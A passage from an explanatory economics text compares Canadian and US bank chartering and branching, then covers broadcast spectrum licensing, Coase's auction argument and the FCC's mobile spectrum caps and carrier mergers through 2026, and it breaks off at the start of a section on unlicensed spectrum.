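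Carr and colleagues think the banks were less generous than that, and that they helped wind up the Ontario and Sovereign banks because they expected the assets to cover the deposits. Several banks refused to join the Sovereign Bank agreement because they doubted the assets would be enough, and the twelve that signed lost an estimated $400,000 to $500,000. The banks never used the arrangement again. When the Bank of Vancouver asked for more help in 1914, the head of the Bank of Montreal wrote that lending without enough security would be "something akin to charity". A small number of banks may find it easier to agree on a rescue than thousands would, but this kind of rescue had ended long before the 1930s.

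Governments did sometimes intervene. In 1924 Quebec lent $15 million in bonds to enable a takeover of the struggling Banque Nationale, partly to keep two French-speaking banks in business.

All the failures in the table involved small banks, so they show little about how a government would treat a large one. The Canadian Bank of Commerce and the Imperial Bank together held about a quarter of the country's deposits when they merged in 1960. The government let Home Bank's depositors lose half their money, but it would have found it very hard to allow the same loss on a quarter of the country's deposits. The savers who left the Weyburn Security Bank for bigger banks may have trusted the bigger banks' loans or guessed that the government would not let those banks close.

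An implicit guarantee of this kind gives large banks an advantage over small ones, because depositors and other lenders will accept lower interest from a bank they expect the state to rescue. After regulators protected all the creditors of Continental Illinois in 1984, the Comptroller of the Currency announced that some banks were too big to fail, and the shares of the banks that the Wall Street Journal listed as such rose. In 1991 Congress tried to end the expectation of rescue by requiring the FDIC to resolve failed banks in the way that cost the insurance fund least.

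### The crisis of 2008

By 2008, six banks held roughly nine-tenths of Canadian bank assets, and none of them failed or needed the government to buy its shares. More than 400 American banks failed between 2008 and 2012, and the government put capital into hundreds of others.

*Why didn't Canada have a banking crisis in 2008* (Bordo, Redish and Rockoff, 2015) traces the difference to institutions the two countries set up in the early nineteenth century. America's fragmented banks left room for securities markets, investment banks and money-market funds to develop alongside them, under several competing regulators. In Canada, the large banks absorbed most mortgage lending and investment banking, so a single supervisor could oversee the main sources of risk.

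The American figures fit this account. According to Kroszner and Strahan, commercial banks' share of the assets of US financial institutions fell from 63 percent in 1922 to 24 percent in 2004, so a bank license covered a shrinking part of the financial business. Even a bank with one office usually had at least one state and two federal regulators.

Canada's mortgage rules also differed. Canadian banks could not lend more than 80 percent of a home's value unless the borrower had mortgage insurance, which the federal government largely backed. They also sold a smaller share of their mortgages than American lenders did. Research on American mortgages found that lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loan, and that those loans defaulted more often. A country with a thousand banks could adopt Canada's mortgage rules and a single supervisor, although the supervisor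 would need many more inspectors.

The six banks also had help from the Canadian state during the crisis. It bought about C$69 billion of insured mortgages from lenders, and the Bank of Canada made large short-term loans to banks. This was liquidity support, which gives a bank cash in exchange for assets that should hold their value. Even a solvent bank can need it when other lenders panic.

Concentrated banking did not protect every country in 2008. Britain had a few large banks with branches throughout the country, and its government still had to rescue Royal Bank of Scotland. The United States had allowed branches across state lines since the 1990s, and by 2005 interstate banks ran almost 40 percent of its bank offices. Kroszner and Strahan suggest that financial integration may even have made the housing boom and bust worse, because the market for mortgage-backed securities let huge sums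 flow into local housing markets. Nationwide branches had protected banks from a bad harvest in one state, but in 2008 house prices fell in much of the country at once.

The Canadian model still had admirers in 2023. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, an analyst at Scotiabank, the modern name of the Bank of Nova Scotia, called Silicon Valley Bank's failure in California that year a further vindication of Canadian banking. But he worked in the industry he was praising, and several Canadian banks by then owned large American operations through which problems abroad could spread to Canada.

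### What customers pay

Critics of the Canadian system complain that fees are high and that new banks enter the market slowly. Customers who dislike one large bank's fees have only a few others of similar size to choose from, and a new bank must win customers from rivals with branches almost everywhere. In 1985 two young Alberta banks failed when the regional economy slumped, which probably discouraged other founders. The C.D. Howe Institute nonetheless judges that the system kept enough competition to be efficient.

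The branching restrictions that protected local US banks from competition made those banks more fragile and also made loans more expensive. Badly run banks kept their customers because better ones could not open nearby. In 1980, the more profitable half of banks held slightly under 50 percent of bank assets in unit-banking states, compared with about 70 percent in states that had long allowed branches. After states allowed branching, interest rates on loans fell, and annual growth in the number of new companies rose by 3.2 percentage points.

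### Why each country kept its rules

In an interview with Columbia Business School, Calomiris gives a political explanation. American small-town banks allied with rural populists to block branching, first in the states and then in Congress. In Canada, the national government chartered the banks, and senators were appointed, so they did not need rural votes.

The Canadian Senate behaved as this account predicts. In 1914 the government introduced a bill to repay the Farmers' Bank's depositors in full, and the Senate delayed it until it lapsed. Members of the governing party had quietly lobbied senators to block it. After the Home Bank failed, the House of Commons voted to pay depositors 35 percent of their claims, and the Senate limited the payment to people with small deposits or proven hardship.

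The contrast between the two countries is clearest in deposit insurance. Eight American states set up insurance schemes between 1907 and 1917, and all eight collapsed in the 1920s after banks took too many risks. Canadian officials studied these failures and rejected insurance, which Canada did not adopt until 1967. Congress had the same evidence but adopted federal insurance in 1933. Small and rural banks wanted insurance to attract deposits and branching limits to keep out large rivals, while large city banks opposed both. Allowing branches would have made American banks safer by spreading their risks, but Congress chose insurance, which let small banks stay small.

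The limits began to loosen in the 1970s, and the bank failures of the 1980s helped to end them. In 1982 Congress let healthy banks buy failed ones across state lines, because few banks in the worst-hit states were strong enough to buy them. West Virginia lifted most of its branching limits in 1984 to help a weak economy. But across the states, Kroszner and Strahan find no correlation between the rate of bank failures and the timing of branching reform.

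The strength of the groups with something to lose predicts the timing better. States where small banks' share of assets was one standard deviation above average reformed about 4.7 years later. Where banks could sell insurance, a similarly large insurance industry delayed reform by about 3.5 years. States with many small companies, which depend on bank loans, reformed about three years sooner.

Small banks were also becoming less able to resist reform, as their share of bank assets fell from 24 percent in 1960 to 17 percent in 1980. Computerized credit scoring let distant banks assess borrowers whom only a local banker had once known, so large banks had more to gain from entering small towns and lobbied harder for permission. If concern for customers had driven reform, it should have come decades earlier, when people had few alternatives to the local bank.

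In 1991 the House of Representatives approved interstate branching by 210 votes to 208, but the bill that contained it failed. Congress passed a similar measure easily in 1994. By then every state except Hawaii had let in banks from other states, so local banks had little protection left to defend.

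## Scarcity as a reason to license: broadcasting and Coase's objection

Bank regulators refused charters because they thought too many banks would be unsafe. In broadcasting, the government justified limiting licenses on the physical ground that there were too few radio frequencies for everyone who wanted one. Economists have attacked this reasoning since the 1950s. The shortage was partly real, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made it worse by the way it handed out television channels.

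### From crowded airwaves to a power to choose

Under a 1912 law, anyone who ran a radio transmitter needed a license from the Secretary of Commerce. Frequencies were plentiful until broadcasting began in the early 1920s. By November 1925 almost 600 stations shared 96 channels, and 175 more had applied. Courts ruled in 1923 and 1926 that the secretary, Herbert Hoover, could not refuse a license because of interference or hold stations to assigned frequencies and hours. He stopped trying in July 1926, and almost 200 new stations went on the air over the next seven months, using any frequency they liked.

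Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created the Federal Radio Commission to license stations when this served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The FCC later replaced the commission.

The Supreme Court relied on this history in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), when it upheld FCC rules on contracts between local stations and the networks that supplied their programs. It went further in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), ruling that the FCC could make a station give reply time to people it had attacked on air. Together the two decisions contain an argument in five steps:

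1. Usable frequencies are limited.
2. Stations that use the same frequency in the same area drown each other out.
3. Some people who want to broadcast therefore cannot. If 100 people want licenses and there are ten frequencies, 90 must go without.
4. The government must choose the ten.
5. The ten hold a privilege that the government has denied to the others, so it can attach conditions, such as airing opposing views.

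The first three steps are mostly engineering. But the number of frequencies is less fixed than the Court suggested in 1943, when it wrote of a "fixed natural limitation". Better equipment fits more stations into the same band, and the government decides how much of the spectrum to reserve for aircraft, police and the military.

By 1969 the Court faced evidence that some channels were unused. In the 100 largest television markets, broadcasters had taken or applied for all 264 commercial channels in the VHF band (channels 2 to 13), but 84 of the 297 in the higher UHF band were free. The Court answered that existing stations owed their audiences and network contracts partly to having been chosen first, so a newcomer on a vacant channel would still be disadvantaged. This changed the argument for regulation, because the FCC could now regulate stations partly on the basis of an advantage that licensing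 itself had given them.

### A price instead of a commission

Economists mainly dispute the fourth step. Leo Herzel, a student at the University of Chicago, proposed selling frequencies to the highest bidder in *"Public Interest" and the Market in Color Television Regulation* (1951). Ronald Coase, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, developed the idea in a 1959 article on the FCC. In his reply to the Court, quoted in Moss and Fein's *Radio Regulation Revisited* (2003), Coase wrote that almost every resource is scarce, and the government does not usually appoint a commission to decide who gets it. Nobody can grow wheat and park cars on the same land at once, but property rights prevent the conflict and prices determine who gets the land.

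In the Court's example, 100 people want ten frequencies partly because a license is free. If the price rises until only ten are willing to pay it, no official has to judge which applicants deserve a license. Coase also saw no reason for a commission to choose among police, taxi companies, oil prospectors and broadcasters (reproduced in the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics*, 2023).

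Property rights could also deal with interference. Suppose two stations in neighboring towns use the same frequency. The second could gain $50,000 a year in advertising by raising its power, but the first would lose $80,000. If the first station owns the right to a clear signal, the second would not gain enough to buy its consent. If the second owns the right to high power, the first can pay it $65,000 a year not to use it, and both are better off. The second station keeps its power low either way. This result, now called the Coase theorem, depends on clear rights and easy bargaining. Bargaining is easy between two stations but might fail among several hundred.

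Dallas Smythe, a former FCC chief economist, dismissed Herzel's plan as something economists dream up to "amuse themselves". According to Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, Coase thought this reply so weak that it convinced him Herzel was right. Coase concluded that Congress had made a mistake because nobody had seriously considered using prices.

### Whether broadcasters wanted the 1927 law

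The economist Thomas Hazlett agreed with Coase about auctions but not about the history. In *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990), he argued that Congress knew about property rights and passed the Radio Act to prevent them.

His main evidence is a November 1926 case in which the Chicago Tribune's station, WGN, sued a newer station that had moved close to its frequency. An Illinois court ordered the newer station to stay at least 50 kilocycles away, reasoning that the first to use a frequency gains a right to it, much as a homesteader gains a right to land. A newcomer could still claim an empty frequency under this rule, whereas under the 1927 act it needed the commission's permission.

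Hazlett sees the act as a bargain in which established broadcasters accepted public-interest duties in return for protection from new rivals, and politicians gained influence over a powerful medium. Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote the act, recalled that commercial broadcasters had first suggested the public-interest standard. The libertarian magazine Reason (2024) reports that the broadcasters' trade association led the lobbying for a commission. Congress re-enacted the whole law in 1934, and Hazlett (2014) treats this as evidence that the law had produced the results Congress wanted.

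On his account, even the chaos of 1926 was avoidable, because the Commerce Department had successfully protected established users until Hoover stopped doing so. Hoover wanted a new law, and the Hoover Institution quotes his complaint that "the very success of the voluntary system" had made it harder to get one. But this does not show that he caused the chaos on purpose, since two courts had ruled against him and the acting attorney general had just advised him that he lacked the power to assign frequencies.

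Moss and Fein accept that lawmakers understood the alternative but think Congress had a better reason to reject it. Its members repeatedly warned that a few owners could control political debate. In 1926 Representative Luther Johnson of Texas argued that if a trust bought every newspaper, others could start new ones, but if it bought the radio stations, "the public will be helpless to establish others". Congress also barred foreigners from holding licenses. Broadcasters seeking protection had little reason to want that, since it left fewer people who could buy their stations.

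Moss and Fein acknowledge that politicians who wanted to help broadcasters could have made the same speeches. The two explanations are also compatible, since a law that Congress passed out of fear of monopoly could still suit the stations that already had licenses. But fear of monopoly is not a good reason to give licenses away, because Congress could have sold them and capped how many one owner could hold. Moss and Fein would reply that the frequencies would still go to whoever could pay most, which they compare to a market in votes.

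### How a channel plan left room for three networks

Television did not produce the many independent voices Congress may have wanted. In 1948 the FCC had so many applications that it froze their processing. The *Sixth Report and Order* (1952) ended the freeze with a national plan that assigned more than 2,000 channels to over 1,200 communities.

Television had only twelve VHF channels, and their signals traveled far, so stations on the same channel had to be a long way apart. The FCC could put several VHF stations in each big city or spread them across many smaller cities. DuMont, the weakest of the four television networks, asked for at least four stations in as many major markets as possible. A network needed a local station in most large cities to carry its programs, and DuMont expected its rivals to take the first two or three.

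The FCC refused. It wanted as many communities as possible to have stations "responsive to local needs", and each state to have a fair share of channels, according to the text reprinted in Broadcasting Telecasting (1952). It also expected healthy competition under its own plan.

Television Digest (1951) had counted the commercial VHF channels in an earlier version of the plan and found 188 cities with one channel, 93 with two, 19 with three, six with four and two with seven. The table shows what this meant for networks if the strongest took one channel in every city, the next strongest took one wherever any were left, and so on.

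| Network | Cities where it could have its own VHF station |
|---|---|
| Strongest | 308 |
| Second | 120 |
| Third | 27 |
| Fourth | 8 |

The final plan had a similar effect. *The Darkened Channels* (1962), a note in the Harvard Law Review, reports that only 33 of the 100 largest markets got more than two VHF channels. CBS and NBC signed up stations in most of the top markets with just two channels.

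The FCC expected UHF stations to fill the gaps. But by 1952 Americans owned more than 17 million television sets that could receive only VHF, according to TV Technology's *Fifty Years Of UHF TV*. UHF stations had small audiences, so they attracted few advertisers and few popular network programs, which gave viewers little reason to buy a set that could receive them. By May 1954, 127 UHF stations were on the air, but companies had lost or given up permits to build another 54, and most UHF stations with VHF competitors were close to insolvency.

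DuMont stopped operating as a network in the mid-1950s. The plan was probably not the only cause, since DuMont was already the weakest network and ABC survived the same shortage of stations. But ABC owned five stations, the most the FCC allowed. A stronger company might have taken ABC's place, but those channels probably could not have supported four networks.

No rule limited the number of networks to three, and the FCC could have made room for more without using more spectrum. CBS had proposed using only UHF in cities that could not have three VHF stations, so that all the stations there would compete on equal terms. The FCC instead mixed the two bands and let all 108 existing stations stay on VHF. Robert Jones, a commissioner who voted against the plan, later wrote that it gave each of those stations "a tremendous windfall". Hazlett cites an estimate that about 80 percent of VHF stations'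 profits were license rent.

### Television without a broadcast channel

For about thirty years, three commercial networks dominated American television. From 1964, new sets had to receive UHF, but the UHF picture was often worse and many of the stations still struggled.

Cable companies weakened the limit by sending programs through wires, which do not use up broadcast frequencies. The FCC at first protected broadcasters by restricting the films, sports and series that cable companies could offer, arguing that cable might ruin local stations, including the UHF stations its own plan had left weak. After the government loosened these restrictions in the late 1970s and early 1980s, cable brought viewers many new channels and gave UHF stations a clear picture. This helped Fox start a fourth network in 1986. Satellite companies and later streaming services added many more channels outside the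 1952 plan.

Broadcasters kept their licenses, but the licenses protected them from fewer competitors than before. Banks had lost protection in a similar way when money-market funds began to attract their depositors.

### What auctions changed

Until the 1980s, the FCC chose between rival applicants by holding hearings on which would best serve the public. When it had to award more than 1,400 licenses for mobile phone service, it asked Congress for permission to hold auctions, but Congress allowed only lotteries. Specialized firms prepared applications for anyone who wanted to enter, and the FCC received nearly 400,000, or about 280 for each license. Hazlett estimates that this wasted between $500 million and $1 billion.

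Congress finally authorized auctions in 1993. The first auction, in July 1994, raised $617 million for ten nationwide paging-type licenses after 47 rounds of bidding. By April 1996, the winning bids in all auctions together had passed $20 billion, although some bidders went bankrupt before they paid.

The 1993 law did not cover over-the-air radio and television, or renewals of existing licenses. Defenders of free broadcast licenses argued that stations owed public service in return. Economists answered that the FCC could write the same duties into a license and then auction it. Hazlett thinks politicians preferred free licenses because a station that depends on official goodwill will adjust its programs without an explicit order, which the First Amendment might forbid.

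Auctions changed how the FCC chose license holders, but the agency still decided how many licenses to offer. Hazlett's figures for three sales of mobile phone spectrum show this.

| Auction | Spectrum in each market | Licenses in each market | Winning bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B blocks, 1994–95 | 60 MHz | 2 | $7.0 billion |
| C block, 1995–96 | 30 MHz | 1 | $9.3 billion |
| D, E and F blocks, 1996–97 | 30 MHz | 3 | $2.5 billion |

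The C block covered as much spectrum as the D, E and F blocks combined. Before the auctions, the FCC chose to offer the C block as one license per market and the same amount of spectrum in the other blocks as three. (The prices are not comparable, because C-block bidders got generous credit.) Buyers could combine licenses, within limits that the FCC set separately, but they could bid only for licenses the FCC had created.

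An auction moves the license rent from the producer to the treasury, but customers still pay it, so auctions can give a government a reason to restrict entry. In the earlier solvent example, each of three license holders made $70 million a year in extra profit, so the government could collect up to $210 million a year by auctioning three licenses. Five licenses, worth $50 million each, would bring in the most, $250 million. Ten would bring in nothing, though customers would pay the lowest price.

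Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, estimate that spectrum auctions have prevented about $17 billion of waste in the United States. They add that policy has stopped well short of what Coase wanted. A landowner can usually change how the land is used, but when auctions began, a UHF station could not switch to selling mobile phone service on its channel. In *Herbert Hoover's Radio Malware Turns 90*, Hazlett complained that the FCC still released new spectrum far too slowly.

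### The scarcity doctrine in court

In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court relied on *Red Lion* to uphold FCC rules against owning a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same community. In 1984 the Court acknowledged criticism of the scarcity argument but said it would not reconsider the argument unless Congress or the FCC signaled that technology had made it obsolete. In 1987 the FCC dropped the fairness doctrine, the broader duty, approved in *Red Lion*, to present both sides of public issues.

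The Court refused to extend the scarcity argument to cable in 1994 and to the internet in 1997, but it did not overrule *Red Lion*. The doctrine therefore appears to remain valid law in 2026, but only for over-the-air broadcasting. The government can put conditions on a local station's programs that it could not impose on a cable channel or website showing the same programs.

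## Spectrum caps and merger review: setting the number of mobile carriers

The FCC's television plan left room for only three commercial networks, though the agency had not chosen that number. It managed competition among mobile phone carriers more deliberately. In 1994 it capped how much spectrum one carrier could hold in any area, which would leave at least four carriers there if all the spectrum was used. The cap ended in 2003. Since then officials have judged mergers one at a time, and the number of national carriers has fallen from six to three.

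### From two carriers to six

In the 1980s the FCC allowed two cellular carriers in each market. The FCC gave one license free to the local telephone company and the other to a randomly chosen competitor, according to *That Escalated Quickly*, a critical history of the policy by the advocacy group Public Knowledge. In 1994 customers in most places still had no third choice.

The FCC then auctioned licenses for a new digital phone service on other frequencies. The existing carriers had a reason to buy them, if only to keep them from rivals. Under the 1994 cap, no company could hold more than 45 megahertz (MHz) of mobile phone spectrum in one area. A cellular carrier already had 25 MHz in its own area, so it could add a small license there but not one of the 30 MHz licenses, the largest on sale.

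By 1999 as many as seven companies were competing in some cities. According to the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review* (2002), the country then had six national carriers: AT&T, Cingular, Nextel, Sprint, Verizon and VoiceStream. Mobile phone prices fell 12.3 percent in 2000, while overall consumer prices rose 3.4 percent. The cap was only partly responsible, because the FCC had also released much more spectrum and carriers had adopted digital equipment that used it better. But without a cap, the two existing carriers in each area could have bought much of the new spectrum.

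### How a cap sets a minimum number of firms

The smallest number of firms that can hold all the spectrum under a cap is the total amount divided by the cap, rounded up. In the 1990s each firm could hold up to 45 MHz of the 180 MHz subject to the cap in each area, so it took at least four firms to hold all of it.

The FCC's *1998 Biennial Regulatory Review* (1999) considers several higher caps. The table shows the fewest firms that each cap would allow and the most concentrated way those firms could divide the spectrum. The last column measures concentration with the HHI, using shares of spectrum instead of shares of customers.

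| Cap | Fewest firms | Most concentrated division | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 MHz | 4 | 45, 45, 45, 45 | 2,500 |
| 55 MHz | 4 | 55, 55, 55, 15 | 2,870 |
| 70 MHz | 3 | 70, 70, 40 | 3,519 |
| 90 MHz | 2 | 90, 90 | 5,000 |

A 55 MHz cap would also require four firms, but the FCC worried that only three of them would be significant competitors.

The cap prevented a few firms from taking all the spectrum, but it guaranteed a minimum number of carriers only if firms wanted all of it. It could not make a thinly populated county profitable for a fourth carrier. Much of the spectrum in rural areas lay unused, and in 1999 the FCC raised the cap there to 55 MHz because it thought these areas could not support many independent networks. Around 2001, 86 percent of metropolitan counties had at least four carriers serving some part of them, compared with 24 percent of rural counties.

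A cap set in megahertz also becomes stricter as the government releases more spectrum. By 2026 the FCC counted 1,123 MHz as suitable for mobile service, and under a 45 MHz cap it would have taken at least 25 firms to use it all. A regulator with such a cap has to raise it regularly or define it as a share of the total.

### Why the FCC gave up the cap

By 1999, large carriers wanted the cap removed. Economists working for Bell Atlantic argued that prices fell sharply when a third carrier entered a market, but hardly at all after a fourth and fifth did. Supporters of the cap submitted a study by the Yankee Group, a research firm, which found that New York's average price per minute fell 18 percent after the first new digital carrier began service and a further 30 percent after the second.

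The FCC rejected the view that three carriers were enough. It also cited a model by the game theorist Reinhard Selten, in which the chance of a cartel is 100 percent with up to four firms, 22 percent with five, and about 1 percent with six. The agency did not fully endorse the model. That was sensible, because under the model a minimum of four firms would not prevent a cartel.

The FCC also preferred a fixed limit to case-by-case review because companies would know in advance which deals they could make, and small firms would not have to pay for long legal fights. It feared that relaxing the cap only in markets with many competitors would start a race to merge, since the first merger in a market might win approval and later ones might not.

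Two years later, the FCC reversed course. In November 2001 the commissioners voted 3 to 1 to raise the cap to 55 MHz everywhere and end it on January 1, 2003 (FCC 2001). The law requires the FCC to review its telecommunications rules every two years and repeal any that competition has made unnecessary. The cap had also begun to hold carriers back. Nobel (2001), in *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap*, reported that Verizon Wireless, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream had reached it in several markets.

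The cap had helped create the competition that the FCC now gave as its reason for repeal. But the FCC also acknowledged that the limited supply of spectrum was a "significant barrier to entry" in metropolitan areas. Newcomers would therefore have trouble replacing carriers lost to mergers. The agency expected to stop harmful mergers by reviewing each one individually.

Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004 and later took the AT&T name, and Sprint merged with Nextel in 2005. That left Verizon, AT&T, Sprint and T-Mobile (formerly VoiceStream) as the four national carriers.

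### The screens that replaced it

The FCC now uses numerical tests, called screens, to find the local markets where a deal needs closer study. The first screen measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), based on carriers' shares of customers. It flags a market if the merger would raise the HHI by at least 100 to a level above 2,800, or by at least 250 to any level.

Suppose four carriers have 35, 30, 25 and 10 percent of the customers. The HHI is

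35² + 30² + 25² + 10² = 1,225 + 900 + 625 + 100 = 2,850

If the last two merge, the new firm has 35 percent, and the HHI becomes

35² + 30² + 35² = 1,225 + 900 + 1,225 = 3,350

The HHI rises by 500, so the merger meets both conditions. The increase is always twice the product of the merging firms' shares, here 2 × 25 × 10. Buying a very small rival can therefore fall short of these conditions. If a carrier with 35 percent bought one with 1 percent, the HHI would rise by only 70, even though customers would have one fewer carrier.

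The second screen flags a market if the buyer would hold about a third or more of the total spectrum, which in most of the country means 385 of the 1,123 MHz. Three carriers could divide all the spectrum without any of them reaching 385 MHz, whereas the original cap would have required four. The FCC also looks more closely if the buyer would hold a third or more of the low-band spectrum (below 1 gigahertz), whose signals travel farther and pass through walls better.

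EchoStar, a smaller carrier, asked for a national screen of 25 percent, according to RCR Wireless' *Echostar accuses T-Mo of ‘anticompetitive’ acquisitions*. A binding cap at that level would have restored the minimum of four carriers, but exceeding a screen only triggers an inquiry.

### From four carriers to three

Regulators blocked AT&T's attempt to buy T-Mobile in 2011, and in 2014 they stopped another deal that would have left three national carriers. By then the Justice Department, which enforces antitrust law separately from the FCC, had adopted a policy of keeping at least four, according to Public Knowledge. But in 2020 T-Mobile, the third-largest carrier, won approval to buy Sprint, the fourth-largest. *Competitive Effects of T-Mobile/Sprint* examines that merger in detail.

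The Justice Department tried to keep the number of carriers at four by creating a replacement for Sprint. It required the merging companies to sell Sprint's prepaid brand Boost Mobile and some spectrum to DISH, a satellite television company that later became part of EchoStar. DISH was supposed to build its own national network.

DISH started with more than 9 million mobile customers in 2020 but had only about 7 million at the end of 2024, or 1.2 percent of the country's mobile connections. In May 2025, only 1.3 million of its customers were on its own network. It served the rest by buying service from AT&T and T-Mobile, the companies it was supposed to challenge. People disagreed about whether DISH counted as a fourth carrier. Warren and Casar, two members of Congress who opposed EchoStar's later spectrum sales, wrote that the 2020 merger had reduced the number of major carriers to three.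 Neenan (2025), in *America Loses Dish, a National Wireless Carrier, in 2025*, counted four carriers at the start of 2025 and three at the end.

In 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened to revoke EchoStar's licenses after the satellite company SpaceX alleged that DISH "barely uses" the spectrum. The previous administration's FCC had given DISH more time to build its network, which Carr opposed, according to Ars Technica's *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum* (2026). EchoStar was also short of money. It delayed about $500 million in interest payments, and a newspaper reported that it was considering bankruptcy. It then agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX for $42.6 billion and began to shut down its network. The threat to its licenses probably made its finances worse, but EchoStar had been losing customers for years.

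The FCC approved both sales on May 12, 2026. Its *Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation* (2026) shows how little the screens restrict a deal. AT&T would hold a third or more of the low-band spectrum in 354 local markets, home to about 65 percent of Americans. The FCC said its screens "are not a hard cap" and found little danger to competition in those markets, mainly because T-Mobile and Verizon also had plenty of spectrum there.

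The HHI screen is based on customers, so it could not detect the loss of a network. The FCC did not apply it, because AT&T was buying spectrum but no customers. Critics objected that the country was losing a fourth network. The FCC replied that EchoStar had never been a significant competitor and that the number of carriers would not change, since Boost would keep selling service over AT&T's network.

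One real cap expired while the FCC was reviewing the sale. For four years after a 2022 auction, no company could hold more than 40 MHz of one 100 MHz band. AT&T had asked for a waiver but no longer needed it once the cap ended on January 4, 2026. After the sale, AT&T would hold the entire band in at least one market.

### Whether three carriers are enough

The telecommunications analyst Blair Levin said "the FCC is fine with three" national carriers "and the DOJ wants four," according to Communications Daily's *Push for a Fourth National Wireless Network Is on Life Support* (2025). Fierce Network reported that FCC Chairman Brendan Carr has said no "magic number" of carriers keeps a market competitive. In July 2026 he cited the three large carriers' falling share prices as a sign of competition, according to PhoneArena (2026).

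The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Gail Slater, took the opposite view in July 2025 when she explained why the department would not sue to stop T-Mobile from buying most of UScellular, a regional carrier. She warned that the deals then under way would "consolidate yet more spectrum in the Big 3's oligopoly", according to PYMNTS. The three companies already had more than 90 percent of mobile subscriptions and over 80 percent of mobile spectrum. But she let the purchase proceed because she expected better network quality to outweigh the loss of UScellular's local plans, according to Fierce Network's *T-Mobile deal to buy UScellular clears DoJ*.

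Carr's evidence is weak, since share prices fall for many reasons. The FCC made a somewhat better argument in its ruling on the AT&T sale, that wireless service prices fell 3.6 percent in the year to March 2026. But in 1999 the FCC had pointed out that market power in a fast-changing industry would probably make prices fall more slowly than they otherwise would. By that standard, a fall in prices does not show that three carriers compete hard enough.

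The FCC also expects satellites to provide new competition. SpaceX is buying about 65 MHz of EchoStar's spectrum for $17 billion to offer service directly to phones. The FCC's *Applications of Spectrum Business Trust 2025-1, Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026) predicts that SpaceX will be able to compete with the ground-based carriers and sets construction deadlines for it. Public Knowledge doubts that satellites have enough capacity to support an independent mobile service. Carr said in May 2026 that the newer satellite-to-phone market should have "at least three facilities-based providers", meaning companies with their own networks, according to IntoMobile's *FCC chair says satellite-to-phone market needs more competition beyond Starlink* (2026).

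### What happened to prices and investment abroad

Europe has more experience with mergers that reduce the number of carriers from four to three. Between 2012 and 2016, Austria, Ireland, Germany and Italy each lost a carrier this way, while regulators blocked similar deals in Denmark and Britain.

Genakos, Valletti and Verboven's *Evaluating market consolidation in mobile communications* (2017) studied carriers in 33 countries from 2002 to 2014. It estimated how prices and investment changed as entry and mergers changed the HHI, a measure of market concentration, and used these estimates to predict the effect of a typical merger. It compared prices using the cost of standard baskets of phone use, according to Oxera's *The European mobile mergers controversy* (2017).

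They predicted on VoxEU, an economics website, that a merger leaving three equal carriers instead of four would raise customers' bills by 16.3 percent and each carrier's investment by 19.3 percent. For mergers between smaller firms, which were more typical of Europe, they predicted increases of 4 to 7 percent in bills and 7.5 to 14 percent in investment per carrier. They found no significant change in the industry's total investment.

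Total investment in a country can fall when it has one carrier fewer, even if each remaining carrier invests more. If four carriers each spend $100 million a year, the total is $400 million. If three carriers remain and each spends 19.3 percent more, the total is about $358 million. Each would have to spend a third more to keep the total at $400 million.

The study's data end in 2014, so they provide little evidence about most of the actual European mergers. BEREC, the body of European telecommunications regulators, found some evidence in 2018 that prices rose after the Austrian, Irish and German mergers. Aimene et al., who favor more mergers, objected that BEREC relied on opaque baskets and should have looked at unit prices. They cited an HSBC analysis that found prices still falling after the Austrian merger.

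Both findings could be correct. Suppose a customer's monthly bill rises from €20 to €21 while the data allowance doubles from 5 to 10 gigabytes. The bill is up 5 percent, but the price per gigabyte has fallen from €4 to €2.10. A customer who wanted more data gains, but one who uses only 5 gigabytes just pays an extra euro. Better technology would have made data cheaper anyway, so a falling price per gigabyte does not show that the merger helped.

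The economic consultancy Compass Lexecon (2023) reviewed the evidence and concluded that mergers from four carriers to three had generally improved value for money and appeared to have improved quality, though it acknowledged that studies differ significantly. The evidence as a whole suggests that losing a fourth carrier probably raises the price of a given amount of service, but better networks may offset some of the increase.

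### Why exit was easier than entry

A government can permit a merger with one decision, but it can create a new carrier only if a company is willing to spend billions on a network before it has enough customers to pay for it. The Justice Department could give DISH spectrum and Boost's customers, but it had no way to ensure that those customers stayed.

DISH may have failed because the market could not support a fourth network. As with reactor vendors, high fixed costs limit how many carriers can make a profit. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, told Communications Daily that having three strong carriers was better than propping up "an anemic competitor that can't get to scale".

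Public Knowledge puts more weight on policy. A large carrier can earn more from each extra megahertz because it already has the customers to fill it, so it can outbid smaller rivals. A regulator that always favors the most intensive use will therefore keep giving spectrum to the largest companies. By that standard, a single carrier with all the spectrum would be best. To keep a fourth carrier, officials may have to let it leave some spectrum underused while it grows.

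DISH's record fits both explanations, since it lost customers in a market where the largest carriers already had most of the spectrum.

Case-by-case review also makes a carrier's exit look harmless. By the time the FCC considered EchoStar's sale, the choice was between AT&T, which could use the spectrum quickly, and EchoStar, which was in financial trouble and might leave it idle. The agency dismissed broader complaints about the three carriers' growing holdings because it examines only the markets and facts in the deal before it. Each approval can then be reasonable even if officials would have rejected the combined result at the start. A fixed cap would prevent that result, but it would not have made EchoStar profitable, and EchoStar's spectrum might have sat unused for years.

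A government can sometimes replace a carrier lost to a merger, as happened in Italy. When two Italian carriers merged in 2016, the European Commission required them to sell spectrum and network sites to the French company Iliad, which started service in Italy in 2018 and won millions of customers. Unlike DISH, Iliad already ran a successful mobile network in its home country.

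## Entry without a license: unlicensed spectrum

In some frequency bands, the FCC approves the equipment and does not license the user. Any American could therefore start transmitting by buying a Wi-Fi router, even as the number of national mobile carriers fell from six to three. *Advanced Wireless Technologies and Public Policy* (Hazlett and Spitzer, 2006) describes this as free entry for anyone whose approved device follows government rules, including power limits. This conditional standard applies to the device rather than its owner, and it does not limit the number of users.

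### A certified device in place of a license

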